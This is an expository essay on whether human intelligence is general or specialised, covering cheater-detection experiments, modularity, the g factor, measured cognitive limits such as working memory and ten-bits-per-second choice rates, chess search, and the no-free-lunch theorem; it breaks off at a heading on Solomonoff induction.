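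Familiarity does not explain the difference. People do badly with everyday rules such as "if I eat cereal, then I drink orange juice", but do well with some unfamiliar ones. *The logic of social exchange* (Cosmides, 1989) describes an experiment about an imaginary tribe in which men prize cassava root as an aphrodisiac, and any man who eats it must have a tattoo on his face. Most people correctly checked the man eating cassava and the man with no tattoo.

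Cosmides proposed that people have an evolved mechanism for detecting cheaters, meaning those who take a benefit without meeting the requirement for it. Cooperation is hard to sustain if cheaters can exploit everyone else, so this mechanism would have been useful. Cosmides and colleagues report that 65–80% of people correctly check whether a rule has been broken when breaking it would amount to cheating, compared with 5–30% when the rule only describes something. They found this pattern in every culture they tested, including the Shiwiar of the Ecuadorian Amazon.

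People looking for cheaters were not simply reasoning more logically. If the rule is reversed to say that if a man has a tattoo, he eats cassava, logic requires checking men with tattoos and men who are not eating cassava. But with reversed rules of this kind, people still tended to choose those who had taken the benefit and those who had not met the requirement.

A rival theory held that people have learned a general method for checking any rule about what is permitted. Cosmides and colleagues tested it by changing small details of the rule or the story. One set of rules required members of a tribe to tie a red volcanic rock around their ankle when they did certain things. Another rule reserved places at a good school for children who lived in the town that paid for it, and volunteers handled the applications.

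| Version | People who chose correctly |
|---|---|
| Wear the rock when going out at night | 20 of 25 (80%) |
| Wear the rock when staying home at night | 13 of 25 (52%) |
| Wear the rock when taking out the garbage | 11 of 25 (44%) |
| Volunteers may have cheated to help their own children | 23 of 34 (68%) |
| Angry volunteers may have broken the rule to cause trouble | 15 of 33 (45%) |
| Forgetful volunteers may have made mistakes | 9 of 33 (27%) |

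Only the version of the rock rule about going out at night controlled a benefit, because the students in the study enjoyed going out. In the school problem, people did best when someone might have broken the rule on purpose and gained by it. A general method for checking permissions should have worked equally well in all six cases.

These results are impressive, though the groups were small. The scores of 52% and 44% are above the usual range for descriptive rules, so people may do slightly better when a rule concerns what they are allowed to do. People also did well on the garbage rule (72%) when the story presented the rock as protection against danger. Cosmides and colleagues attribute this to a separate mechanism for avoiding hazards. They cite brain imaging, and evidence that brain damage can impair reasoning about exchange but spare reasoning about precautions. This independent evidence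 matters because without it they could explain each new success by adding another mechanism.

### Cheating or relevance?

In 1995 Dan Sperber, Francesco Cara and Vittorio Girotto argued instead that people hardly reason about the cards at all. In their view, people form a sense of which facts are relevant as they read and understand the problem, then choose the cards that match it. If so, it should be possible to make a descriptive rule easy to test by drawing attention to the cases that would break it.

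One of their problems, which Sperber and Girotto reproduce, concerns a prince who abolishes unemployment benefits and claims that his country has no serious economic problems because anyone of working age there has a job. A journalist has four cards, each giving a citizen's age and whether that person has a job. When asked which cards to check, 70% of people correctly chose the person of working age and the person without a job. Nobody in the story was cheating, but the prince's remark made people think of the unemployed. When he said instead that anyone over 65 had no job, only 25% chose correctly. People have no common word for someone who works past 65, and the prince no longer seemed to be denying anything important.

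The same approach can make a rule about permission hard to reason about. In a later study, Girotto, Sperber and two colleagues used the rule that travellers to East Africa must have a cholera vaccination. When people had to check whether a travel agency's clients had obeyed the rule, 62% chose correctly. When they learned that the rule was no longer in force and had to check whether misinformed clients had obeyed it anyway, only 15% chose correctly. Most looked for clients who had followed the rule.

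Cosmides, Tooby and Laurence Fiddick replied in 2000 that a specialised mechanism should override a more general one when both apply. The sense of relevance might then guide people in most problems, with the cheater detector taking over in those that involve an exchange. Sperber and Girotto answer that the card task cannot settle the matter, because people have to understand the problem before any cheater detector could operate. In *A cheater-detection module?*, Scott Atran also rejected the evolutionary interpretation of the results.

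The prince's problem shows that people can do well on the card task without looking for cheaters, but they could still have a cheater detector. Cosmides and colleagues did predict the effect of the volunteers' motives, though a relevance theorist could reply that a story about dishonest parents naturally makes people think of children from outside the town. The card task therefore provides only moderate support for a cheater-detection module.

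Sperber and Girotto think the ability to understand what others mean is an evolved module, so they are not defending a general-purpose mind. But even this specialised ability would have an extremely wide range, because people can talk about anything from cassava to economic policy.

### Old mechanisms and new inputs

Sperber distinguished a module's *proper domain* from its *actual domain* to explain how modules could cope with things that did not exist when they evolved. The proper domain is the information the module evolved to process, and the actual domain is everything in the present environment that sets it off. A mechanism that evolved to recognise faces, for example, also responds to photographs, masks and cartoons. Culture can greatly extend what a module does, because people can make things that set it off.

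Reading is the best-studied example. Writing is only about 5,000 years old, and until recently most people could not read, so natural selection has had little chance to produce a mechanism for reading. Yet in skilled readers, a small area on the underside of the brain's left hemisphere responds strongly to written words. It lies in nearly the same place whether people read English, Hebrew or Chinese.

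The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Laurent Cohen propose that learning to read takes over part of the visual system that already recognises objects, a process they call *neuronal recycling*. This area suits reading because it can pick out fine shapes, such as the places where lines meet, and is well connected to the brain's language areas. In 2010 Dehaene and colleagues compared adults who could not read with others who had learned as children or as adults. The better people read, the more strongly the area responded to words. Its response to faces was slightly weaker in those who could read.

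The area's older function may also explain why many children confuse b and d. A cup is the same cup whether its handle points left or right, so ignoring the difference helps in recognising objects. Children learning to read have to learn to notice this difference in letters.

Brain areas often seem to take on several jobs. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an area once thought to be only for faces also responds to cars and birds, and Broca's area, long associated with speech, also helps people recognise and plan actions. This fits poorly with Fodor's idea that each module has its own circuits. But specialisation still matters in Dehaene's account of recycling, because he thinks that people can learn a cultural skill only if it is close enough to something the brain already does.

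### Can specialised parts add up to general competence?

A mind made of narrow mechanisms could still have broad abilities, because a set of mechanisms can do more than any one of them. Reading, for example, combines vision and language. Twenty mechanisms can form 190 different pairs and 1,140 groups of three, though many of these combinations would be useless.

The answer depends largely on how strictly we define a module. In *Modularity in cognition* (2006), Clark Barrett and Robert Kurzban argue for a broad definition that includes any mechanism with a specialised function. A mechanism for comparing plans or holding information in mind could qualify even if people used it for every subject. Burkart and colleagues point out that massive modularity in this broad sense is compatible with general intelligence. So even if the mind is modular in this sense, we can infer little from that about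 how much people can learn.

Some modules may not have evolved at all. Burkart and colleagues distinguish *primary modules*, which evolved for particular tasks, from *secondary modules*, skills that become fast and automatic through practice. A student who has solved hundreds of equations, for example, no longer has to think about each step. A mind may have hundreds of specialised skills because it is good at learning them. Learned skills can look much like instincts, so speed and ease are poor evidence that a skill evolved.

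The strongest argument for general mechanisms is that a mind made of modules would still need some way to choose among them and combine their results, especially for a problem that none of them evolved to solve.

### The case for general mechanisms

Dan Chiappe and Kevin MacDonald argued in 2005 that evolution produced general mechanisms for learning and reasoning as well as specialised ones. Our ancestors had to cope with changing surroundings and problems that did not recur in the same form, and specialised mechanisms could not have covered them all. Chiappe and MacDonald also answered the objection that a general mechanism would have no way to determine which goals to pursue. Evolved motives such as hunger, fear and affection set the goals, and people can then try any means of reaching them, so a hungry person can hunt, farm or write software for a living.

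Brain research provides some direct support. The neuroscientist John Duncan identified a set of areas in the frontal and parietal lobes, which he calls the *multiple-demand network*, that become more active as a task gets harder, across many kinds of task. In 2013 Evelina Fedorenko, Duncan and Nancy Kanwisher scanned people doing seven tasks, including arithmetic and remembering words or locations. They examined each person's brain separately because averaging across people can blur neighbouring specialised areas together. The same areas generally responded more to the harder version of each task.

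Damage to this network also tends to lower people's scores on tests that involve unfamiliar problems. Duncan suggests that the network helps people divide a complex task into simpler parts and concentrate on what each part requires. It works together with specialised areas for things such as vision and language. Brain scans cannot show that an area performs exactly the same operation in every task. Still, the network is hard to explain if every mechanism in the mind deals with only one subject.

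### What the g factor shows

Many psychologists cite the *g* factor as evidence for general intelligence. In 1904 Charles Spearman found that pupils who did well in one school subject tended to do well in others. For example, marks in French and English had a correlation of 0.67, which means that one mark accounted for about 45% of the variation in the other (0.67 squared).

The g factor summarises the correlations between people's scores on different mental tests. According to Burkart and colleagues, it typically accounts for about 40% of the variation in scores across a varied set of tests. It also predicts success at school and work, and is closely related to working memory. The correlations between test scores are among the most reliable findings in psychology, but they don't establish that a single general ability causes them.

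To see why, suppose that people have 100 separate abilities, all equally important and unrelated to each other, and that each test draws on 50 of them at random. Two tests will share about 25 abilities, so their scores will correlate at about 25/50, or 0.5. Every test will correlate positively with every other, and the usual calculation will produce a g factor, even though the model contains no general ability.

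Two more recent theories are more realistic:

- *Mutualism*, which Han van der Maas and colleagues proposed in 2006, starts with separate abilities that help each other grow. A good memory makes it easier to learn words, and a large vocabulary makes it easier to learn to reason. The abilities become correlated as a child develops.
- *Process overlap theory*, which Kristof Kovacs and Andrew Conway proposed in 2016, holds that each test uses several mental processes. Most tests use some of the same processes for controlling attention and memory, so a weakness in these lowers many scores.

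Process overlap theory includes processes that people use in many different tasks, so it is compatible with a fairly general mind. It rules out only the claim that g is itself one of those processes.

Even if g had a single cause, that would not show how much people can learn. If everyone had the same abilities, there would be no differences for g to summarise, but people could still learn law, music and engineering. And if everyone could learn only three simple tasks, those who were good at one might also be good at the other two, which would produce a strong g factor even though people could learn very little.

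### g in mice and monkeys

Burkart and colleagues reviewed experiments that gave mice a range of tasks, such as learning mazes and telling smells apart. A g factor usually accounted for 30–40% of the variation in performance, nearly as much as in people. This percentage doesn't measure breadth, because if it did, a mouse would be almost as general as a human. Burkart and colleagues also warn against using the percentage to judge how important general intelligence is in a species.

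They give other reasons to think that some animals have a general ability. Mice with high g scores did better at tasks that seem to require reasoning, and training their working memory raised their g scores. The evidence from apes is mixed. A study of 99 chimpanzees found a g factor, but an earlier analysis of data from Esther Herrmann's team found none in either chimpanzees or young children.

In a study of 62 primate species, those that innovated more also tended to use more tools, learn more from each other, deceive each other more and get more food from hidden places. A single factor accounted for 65% of the variation in these behaviours, and species with larger brains scored higher on this factor. These correlations would be surprising if each ability had evolved entirely separately.

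Burkart and colleagues conclude that humans and many other animals have both primary modules and general intelligence. They think general intelligence evolves most readily in species whose young can learn from others, since this makes slow and uncertain learning more worthwhile.

Commentaries published with their article question much of this. Arden and Zietsch argue that harmful mutations often damage several abilities at once, which would produce a g factor even in an animal with only separate modules. Arslan and colleagues agree. They note that people's test scores also correlate with their health and height, which nobody attributes to a general thinking ability. They add that if g reflected a core ability, training that ability should improve many others, but most training studies in people have found no such benefit.

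Amici and colleagues accept that general intelligence and modules probably coexist, but think several broad abilities may describe animals better than a single one. Their own study of seven primate species had found no general factor. Buskell and Halina object that Burkart and colleagues use "domain-general" for several things, from flexible behaviour to reasoning with beliefs. They also mention octopuses, which solve problems well but spend little time together, so they fit poorly with a theory based on social learning.

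These objections seriously weaken g as evidence for general intelligence, in people and in animals. They apply much less to the experiments on what people can learn, because those experiments do not depend on correlations between test scores.

### Is general intelligence an adaptation to novelty?

In 2004 the psychologist Satoshi Kanazawa tried to reconcile general intelligence with evolutionary psychology. He proposed that it evolved as one more specialised mechanism, for dealing with rare and unfamiliar problems such as a sudden flood or a fire started by lightning, and became far more important when people began to live in surroundings full of new things. He predicted that intelligent people would be better at solving new kinds of problem, but no better at old ones such as finding a mate or dealing with friends.

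Denny Borsboom and Conor Dolan replied in 2006 that Kanazawa had confused an adaptation with the g factor. An adaptation, such as the heart, is a feature that individuals have because it helped their ancestors survive and reproduce. The g factor describes differences within a population, so no individual has a g factor the way each has a heart. Evolution may have given everyone an ability to solve new problems, but the g factor is not evidence that it did.

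Scott Barry Kaufman and colleagues tested Kanazawa's prediction in 2011 by giving 112 people 70 versions of Wason's card task. As in earlier studies, people did better with rules about social exchange and precautions than with arbitrary rules. But those with higher g scores tended to do better on all three kinds of rule, and the relationship was about equally strong for each. Intelligence seems to help even with problems that people may have evolved special mechanisms to solve.

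Borsboom and Dolan's objection does not rule out Kanazawa's broader idea that people evolved an ability to handle unfamiliar problems. Kanazawa called this ability domain-specific because it evolved for one purpose. But it would be broad whatever it evolved for, like the ability that took people from spears to rockets.

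## Where do human abilities measurably fall short?

An ability can be broad and still weak. Psychologists and neuroscientists have measured how much people can hold in mind, how complicated a problem they can grasp and how fast they can make choices, and found that all three are quite limited. These limits would be evidence of specialised intelligence only if they were much tighter on tasks our ancestors never faced.

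### About four things at once

In 1956 the psychologist George Miller wrote that people can briefly remember about seven items, such as digits they have just heard. Cowan (2001), in *The magical number 4 in short-term memory*, argued that the real limit is three to five, and that people reach seven by combining items into *chunks*. A chunk is a group of things with strong associations to each other and weak ones to whatever else the person is holding in mind. The letters FBICBSIBMIRS are twelve items to most people, but only four chunks to someone who recognises the abbreviations FBI, CBS, IBM and IRS.

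To measure the limit, a researcher has to stop people from forming larger chunks. Cowan drew on four kinds of evidence:

- Some experiments show people too much at once. In 1960 George Sperling flashed a grid of letters for a twentieth of a second, and people could name only four or five however many he showed. They had briefly seen more, because they could name most of any one row if a tone told them straight afterwards which row to report.
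- Others prevent silent rehearsal, for example by having people repeat a single word aloud while the items appear.
- Performance sometimes changes abruptly. People can tell at a glance how many dots they see up to about four, but with more dots they slow down and make more mistakes.
- When people recall long lists, they tend to produce the items in clusters of about four.

Cowan listed seven rival views, including the view that memory is limited by time rather than by the number of items. *A balancing act of the brain*, a brain-imaging study, suggests that adults normally hold four or five items in memory but have a reserve of up to seven. Oberauer (2019), in *Working Memory Capacity Limits Memory for Bindings*, gave people lists of words and tested them on one word at a time. People made more mistakes with longer lists, but their wrong answers were usually other words from the same list.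 They still knew which words they had seen but had lost track of which word went where.

The limit is low whichever account is right. It is also about the same for letters on a screen and for spoken lists, so it seems to be a general weakness rather than a difficulty with unfamiliar material.

### Problems with too many parts

Remembering four separate things is easier than working out how they affect each other. In *How Many Variables Can Humans Process?* (2005), Graeme Halford and three colleagues tested this by showing 30 academics bar charts of invented data and asking them to complete sentences describing the pattern. In a simple problem, people might prefer fresh cakes to frozen ones, with a stronger preference for chocolate cakes than for carrot cakes. A harder problem might add that the size of that difference depends on whether the cakes are iced. Nobody can solve such a problem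 one variable at a time, because each variable alters the effect of the others.

Accuracy and speed fell significantly between three variables and four. With five, the academics did no better than chance, and some said they kept losing track. Halford and colleagues concluded that people can reason about at most four interacting variables at once. This was one small study with one kind of problem, so the limit may not apply to everything, but the figure is close to Cowan's.

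People also struggle with long rules, even when the problem has few parts. In 1961 Roger Shepard, Carl Hovland and Herbert Jenkins used eight figures, one for each combination of two colours, two shapes and two sizes. They chose four as a category, and people learned by trial and error which ones belonged. There are 70 ways to choose the four, but only six kinds of category, because swapping black for white or colour for size leaves the logic unchanged.

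| Kind | Example of a category | Properties named in the shortest rule |
|---|---|---|
| I | Black shapes | 1 |
| II | Black triangles and white squares | 4 |
| III | Large black shapes and small triangles | 4 |
| IV | Shapes with at least two of these properties: black, triangular, large | 5 |
| V | Black shapes except the small square, plus the small white square | 6 |
| VI | Shapes with exactly one, or all three, of these properties: black, triangular, large | 10 |

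The last column counts how many times the shortest rule names a property, if the rule can combine properties only with "and", "or" and "not". The rule for kind II, for example, is "black and triangular, or white and square". People learned kind I most easily, then II. Kinds III to V were harder and about equally difficult. Kind VI was the hardest because people can do little better than memorise every shape.

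Jacob Feldman extended the research to 41 kinds of category in *Minimization of Boolean complexity in human concept learning* (2000). He reported that a category's difficulty rises in proportion to the length of its shortest rule. Ronaldo Vigo pointed out in 2006 that some of Feldman's rules could be shorter. Based on the corrected lengths in the table, types II and III should be equally hard, but Shepard's team had found type II easier. Rule length therefore predicts the general trend better than the exact order.

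A computer that stores a list of the right answers learns all six kinds equally easily. People have an inductive bias toward short rules, which slows them down when the rule is long but helps in any subject where simple explanations tend to be right. Legg and Hutter's measure of universal intelligence gives simple environments the most weight, so a learner with a similar preference would score higher on it.

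### Ten bits per second

*The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) estimates how fast people can turn information into action, in *bits* per second. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely.

A fast typist copying a manuscript at 120 words a minute makes 10 keystrokes a second, at five characters a word. Claude Shannon, who founded information theory, estimated in 1951 that each character of English carries only about one bit, because a reader can often guess the next letter. If all 26 letters were equally likely, each would carry about 4.7 bits. The typist's rate is therefore about 10 bits a second rather than 47. As Meister told The Transmitter, this means the typist could produce about 1,000 different strings of letters in the next second (2^10 is 1,024).

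The calculation ignores how hard the typist hits each key, because this does not change the text. The same calculation works for tasks that involve little movement. In Speed Cards, a memory sport, the record holder in 2018 memorised the order of a shuffled pack after looking at it for 12.74 seconds. A pack has about 2^226 possible orders, so he took in about 226 bits, or about 18 bits a second.

| Activity | Bits per second |
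|---|---|
| Memorising binary digits (world record) | 4.9 |
| Pressing the key that matches a light | about 5 |
| Playing Tetris at the highest level | about 7 |
| Typing English at 120 words a minute | 10 |
| Inspecting a Rubik's cube before solving it blindfolded | 11.8 |
| Listening to English | about 13 |
| Memorising a pack of cards | 17.7 |
| Reading English | 28–45 |
| Recognising objects | 30–50 |
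| Speaking, in 17 languages | 39 |

Many of these figures come from champions. The New York Times (2024) reports that volunteers in a large Finnish study typed an average of 51 words a minute, or about 4 bits a second. The light-sensitive cells in one eye can transmit about 1.6 billion bits a second, and nobody knows why people use so little of that information.

Scientific American's *The Unbelievable Slowness of Thinking* gives a range of 5 to 20 bits a second for human thinking, but Zheng and Meister's figures reach 50. Some of the spread comes from how researchers account for predictability. The estimate of 39 bits a second for speech does not fully account for how well listeners can guess what comes next. Bergey and DeDeo (2024), in *From "um" to "yeah"*, used a language model to estimate how predictable each word was in recorded conversations, and got 13 bits a second. They add that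 some seconds of speech carry far more information than others.

Ten bits a second is a rough speed for making choices, not for everything the brain does. Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist at Case Western Reserve University, told The New York Times that including the unconscious signals people use to stand and walk would give a "vastly higher" rate, though he found the argument convincing for conscious tasks. Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, makes a similar point about the Rubik's cube. The measure counts the solver's choice of which face to turn, but not the grip, muscle movements and small corrections that carry it out.

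Speech and object recognition, which evolution plausibly shaped, are among the fastest activities, while tasks involving binary digits or lights are among the slowest. This only weakly supports LeCun's case for specialisation, because reading is also fast and the speeds differ only several-fold. Typing, Tetris and memorising cards are all recent inventions with little in common, yet the best performers manage between 7 and 18 bits a second at each, which looks more like one speed limit on many kinds of task than specialisation.

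### Why people lose at chess

According to The Decoder, LeCun said that people "suck" at chess because they explore possible moves too slowly and have too little memory to keep track of them. The standard method that chess programs use shows what he means:

1. The program lists its legal moves, then the opponent's replies to each, then its own replies to those. The positions form a branching *tree*.
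2. At a chosen depth it stops and gives each position a score, for example by counting the pieces left on each side.
3. It works backwards through the tree. On the opponent's turns it assumes the reply that is worst for itself, and on its own turns it picks the move with the best result.

A typical chess position has about 35 legal moves. After each player has moved once, there are 35^2, or 1,225, possible sequences. After two moves each there are 1.5 million, and after three there are 1.8 billion. Programs save time by skipping branches that cannot affect the decision. For example, once a program finds a reply that refutes a move, it doesn't need to examine the other replies. In the best case, this reduces the number of final positions to examine from 1.8 billion to about 86,000.

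Deep Blue could examine about 200 million chess positions a second when it beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. A person checking one position a second would need about 24 hours to get through 86,000. People cannot make up the difference by considering several moves at once, because even grandmasters think through them one by one, as Zheng and Meister note.

LeCun referred to *breadth-first* search, which stores every position at one depth before going deeper. Most chess programs instead follow one line to its end before trying the next, which takes far less memory. LeCun's explanation is still right in substance, because even this method is hard for a person, who has to remember the current line, the best result so far and the moves still to try.

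Strong chess players manage by searching less. Masters have learned thousands of familiar patterns, which they remember as single units, or chunks, and which suggest good moves. In 1973 William Chase and Herbert Simon showed people a position from a real game for five seconds. A master could put back about 16 pieces and a beginner about four. When the pieces were placed at random, the master did no better than the beginner, though later studies found a small advantage for masters.

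Goldfeder and colleagues argue that Magnus Carlsen, often called the greatest player ever, is good at chess only by human standards, because writing a program that beats him is not especially hard. That is a fair judgement of how well people play, but it does not show that chess lies outside a special range of tasks that suit humans, because machines also match or beat most people at tasks that evolution did prepare people for, such as recognising faces. In 2018 Jonathon Phillips and colleagues found that the best face-recognition program was about as good as forensic examiners at telling whether two photographs showed the same person, and better than untrained students.

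Hassabis replied to LeCun that Carlsen may fall short of perfect play because he has limited memory and time, but that it is amazing people invented chess in the first place. People also invented the programs that beat Carlsen. LeCun's supporters could point out that writing a chess program doesn't make anyone a stronger player, but it is another skill that people have learned, which supports Hassabis's point about the breadth of human learning.

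### What feels easy

Both LeCun and Goldfeder's team support their case with *Moravec's paradox*. The roboticist Hans Moravec wrote in 1988 that it was comparatively easy to make computers play checkers or take intelligence tests at an adult level, but very hard to give them a one-year-old's ability to see and move. He attributed this to natural selection having had hundreds of millions of years to improve perception and movement in animals, but little time to improve abstract reasoning, which is recent.

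If Moravec is right, how hard a task feels is a poor guide to how much computation it needs. Picking up a cup feels easy because large parts of the brain handle it unconsciously. Long division feels hard, but a cheap calculator does it instantly. People are therefore likely to overlook their most impressive abilities and to think of chess as the height of intelligence.

LeCun says that robots still cannot do what any cat can. But machines have caught up in parts of perception. Zheng and Meister describe AlexNet, a 2012 program that sorted photographs into 1,000 categories with 650,000 artificial neurons, about as many neurons as there are in a few square millimetres of human cortex. Recognising objects may need less machinery than Moravec's explanation suggests, though moving safely around a cluttered kitchen has proved harder for robots.

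The paradox is good evidence that people have specialised equipment for seeing and moving. It also supports LeCun's warning that we misjudge the range of our own abilities. It is much weaker evidence that people cannot learn skills outside that specialised equipment, since millions of students have learned calculus even though it feels hard.

### Learning to echolocate

Goldfeder and colleagues say that many animals echolocate and that humans cannot do so "at a high level", but they cite no research on people who try. Some blind people click their tongues and listen to the echoes to find out what is around them. In *Human click-based echolocation* (2021), Liam Norman, Lore Thaler and two colleagues tested whether other people could learn to do this.

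In one study, 12 blind and 14 sighted people, aged 21 to 79, trained in echolocation in 20 sessions over ten weeks. They practised judging the size and orientation of objects from echoes and finding their way through virtual corridors. Both groups improved considerably, and on some tasks they ended up about as good as expert echolocators. Neither age nor blindness limited how fast they learned, and they could apply the skill to tasks they had not practised. Three months later, all the blind participants reported that they could get around better.

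Goldfeder and colleagues are right that bats echolocate far better than humans. A bat can catch an insect in the dark, partly because its calls have wavelengths of less than a centimetre. Human clicks have wavelengths of around 10 centimetres, and objects much smaller than that return only faint echoes. Much of the gap therefore comes from human mouths and ears, not from an inability to learn. In 2015 Jascha Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues described a headset that sends out ultrasonic chirps and slows the echoes so that people can hear them. Wearers could judge an object's direction and distance with little training.

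Echolocation is not entirely foreign to us, since it relies on hearing and a sense of space, both of which evolved. Even so, it is a poor example of a task that people cannot adapt to, because they can learn it in only ten weeks.

### Griffiths on the uses of limitation

The cognitive scientist Thomas Griffiths thinks limits help explain what human intelligence is like. In *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations* (2020), he argues that people face three restrictions machines can often avoid.

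Each person must learn everything within one lifetime. AlphaZero learned chess by playing 44 million games against itself, more than any person has time to play. People therefore need strong inductive biases to learn from a few examples.

People also have limited computing power, and they can't add to it the way an engineer can run a program on more processors. So they have to break large problems into smaller ones and choose what to think about, as chess masters do when they consider only a few promising moves.

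Finally, human communication is limited. One computer can copy everything another has learned, whereas a person must pass on knowledge through speech, writing and demonstration. Griffiths connects this limit with language, teaching and cumulative culture.

His account explains why a machine might solve the same problems as people in a very different way. It is less convincing as a full explanation of human abilities, because other animals share all three limits. A mouse has less time and a smaller brain than a person and cannot copy its memories either, yet mice have not developed schools. The limits may explain why people need to learn quickly and cooperate, but their ability to do so must have another explanation.

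On this account, human limits are also weaker evidence of specialisation. People have one short life and cannot predict which skills they will need, so they have good reason to rely on assumptions that work in many subjects.

### Which limits can people get round?

Few of the measured limits yield completely to practice or to tools, and most have some part that neither has changed.

| Limit | Effect of practice | Effect of tools | What remains |
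|---|---|---|---|
| Items in mind | Larger chunks of familiar material | Paper holds any number of items | About four chunks at once |
| Interacting variables | Experts can treat several as one | Software can handle many more than five | About four considered together |
| Long logical rules | People can memorise particular rules | A computer can apply a rule of any practical length | Short rules are easier to discover |
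| Speed of choice | A typist can go from 4 to 10 bits a second | Each choice can achieve more | Roughly ten bits a second |
| Searching ahead in chess | Patterns replace much of the search | A program does the searching | One line of thought at a time |
| Echolocation | Large gains within weeks | A headset makes ultrasound audible | The range of unaided hearing |

The student who learned to repeat nearly 80 digits did it by grouping several digits into each chunk. Experts similarly combine several variables into one, as a driver does by thinking about speed instead of distance and time separately.

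Some engineers hope brain implants will let people communicate faster. Elon Musk has said his company Neuralink aims to solve the "bandwidth problem". Zheng and Meister predict that even with an implant, his brain would communicate at about 10 bits a second, so a telephone would serve him just as well. Jiang is more cautious. He expects implants to help people whose bodies cannot carry out their intentions, and says nobody has yet measured whether a faster stream of thoughts exists inside the brain. But he thinks very large gains are unlikely, because a person still has to form each intention and confirm that it is what they want to express.

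Tools can also let people solve problems they still can't fully grasp. Someone who enters Halford's five-variable problem into a statistics program will get the right prediction, but may still be unable to picture how all five variables interact.

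## Does the no-free-lunch theorem rule out general intelligence?

The limits on what people can hold in mind and how fast they can make choices are facts about human brains, and another kind of mind might not share them. Some researchers also argue that a mathematical result, the *no-free-lunch theorem*, rules out general intelligence in any mind, human or machine.

The theorem is a family of results. In 1996 David Wolpert proved that all methods of learning from examples predict unseen cases equally well on average, if every possible problem counts equally. A year later he and William Macready proved a similar result about search, such as looking for the highest point in an unknown landscape. Averaged over all possible landscapes, a method that heads uphill finds high ground no sooner than one that tries new spots at random. In both results, a method that does better than another on some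 problems does worse on others.

Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, trace the idea back to the philosopher David Hume. The Sun has risen every day so far, but this does not logically guarantee that it will rise tomorrow. Anyone who expects it to relies on an assumption about how the past relates to the future.

### A proof with three berries

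Suppose an island has red, blue and black berries, and each kind is either safe to eat or not. A *function* here is a list of answers, one for each kind. Each of the three kinds has two possible answers, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 functions. A learner finds out whether the red and blue berries are safe and has to predict whether the black ones are. The table shows how two simple learners do, one that expects black berries to be like blue ones and one that expects the opposite.

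| Red | Blue | Black | "Same as blue" | "Opposite of blue" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Safe | Safe | Right | Wrong |
| Safe | Safe | Unsafe | Wrong | Right |
| Safe | Unsafe | Safe | Wrong | Right |
| Safe | Unsafe | Unsafe | Right | Wrong |
| Unsafe | Safe | Safe | Right | Wrong |
| Unsafe | Safe | Unsafe | Wrong | Right |
| Unsafe | Unsafe | Safe | Wrong | Right |
| Unsafe | Unsafe | Unsafe | Right | Wrong |

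Both are right for exactly four of the eight functions, and so is any other learner that follows a fixed rule. The functions form four pairs, and the two functions in each pair are the same for red and blue berries but differ for black ones. The learner has the same evidence for both, so it makes the same prediction, which is right for one and wrong for the other. This is true of a botanist, a neural network or a rule that always predicts "unsafe". A learner that tosses a coin also averages four.

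Ebtekar and colleagues prove the general case by the same kind of counting. Suppose there are n inputs with k possible labels each, and the learner has seen the labels of m inputs. Then k^(n−m) functions fit what it has seen, and for any unseen input, each possible label appears in exactly k^(n−m−1) of those functions. In the berry example, n is 3, k is 2 and m is 2, so two functions fit, and they give black berries different labels.

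In one of their examples, the inputs and labels are the whole numbers from 0 to 18. A learner sees that 4 goes to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11, and has to predict the label for 0. Most people would guess 0, but of the about 288 quintillion functions that fit the three examples, only one in 19 sends 0 to 0.

### Counting every function equally

The proof depends on giving all the functions equal weight. Suppose instead that berries on an island tend to be alike, so that "all safe" and "all unsafe" are each three times as likely as any of the other six functions. The learner that expects black berries to be like blue ones is then right for functions with 8 out of a total weight of 12, or two-thirds of the time, while the one that expects the opposite is right a third of the time.

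Equal weights amount to assuming that a separate toss of a fair coin determines each label, so the labels already seen give no information about the rest. A learner that started with this assumption would still give tails a 50% chance after a thousand heads in a row.

By this average, a person learns no better than a mouse or the painted stone, even though people actually learn more than mice, and mice more than stones. The average would be the same whether human intelligence was broad or narrow, so it cannot be measuring what either side in the dispute means by intelligence.

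### Chollet, Yudkowsky and a coin

In a 2017 essay, quoted in Yudkowsky's reply published by MIRI, François Chollet wrote that we know "for a fact" from the theorem that there is no general intelligence. He reasoned that no method can beat chance across all possible problems, and concluded that intelligence makes sense only in relation to a specific problem. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson called the theorem trivial and said that citing it to establish limits on AI was "not a promising sign".

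Yudkowsky answered with a series of increasingly general ways to predict a coin that may not be fair. The narrowest always gives heads a 73% chance. It is ideal for a coin that lands heads 73% of the time and bad for most others.

*Laplace's rule of succession* works for a coin with any bias. After M heads and N tails, it estimates the chance of heads on the next toss as (M + 1)/(M + N + 2). Before the first toss, the estimate is 1/2. After four heads and no tails it is 5/6, and after 150 heads and 75 tails it is about two-thirds. If the coin lands heads 73% of the time, the estimate will be close to 73% after a couple of hundred tosses.

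But the rule uses only the totals, so the order of the tosses makes no difference. If the sequence is HTTHTTHTTHTT, a person soon sees that HTT is repeating and becomes nearly certain of each new toss. Under Laplace's rule, the predicted chance of heads just approaches one-third. After those 12 tosses, the rule gives a 13% probability that the next three will be HTT, barely better than the 12.5% from guessing. The fixed 73% rule gives 5%.

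A standard way to score such predictions is to add up the *loss* on each toss, which is log₂(1/p) bits, where p is the probability the predictor gave to the actual outcome. The loss for a 50% prediction is always one bit, while the loss for a confident prediction is much smaller if it is right and much larger if it is wrong. The table shows the approximate average loss over 1,000 tosses.

| Predictor | Fair coin | Coin that lands heads 73% of the time | HTT repeating |
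|---|---|---|---|
| Always 50% heads | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Always 73% heads | 1,172 | 841 | 1,410 |
| Laplace's rule | 1,004 | 846 | 924 |

A fair coin makes every sequence equally likely, so its column also gives the no-free-lunch average. No predictor can average fewer than 1,000 bits in that column. Laplace's rule uses about four bits more than guessing there, but 154 fewer with the biased coin and 76 fewer with the repeating pattern. Yudkowsky concluded that broad competence may not be a free lunch but is "not all that expensive". This is true of Laplace's rule, but not of the fixed 73% rule, which falls further behind guessing the longer a fair coin is flipped.

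People don't beat Laplace's rule on every sequence. They often see streaks and patterns in the tosses of a fair coin, while the rule's predictions stay close to 50%. Yudkowsky called his ordering informal, and it holds only for sequences the real world is likely to produce. It still answers Chollet's argument, because one predictor can be much more general than another without beating chance on all possible sequences.

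### Solomonoff induction

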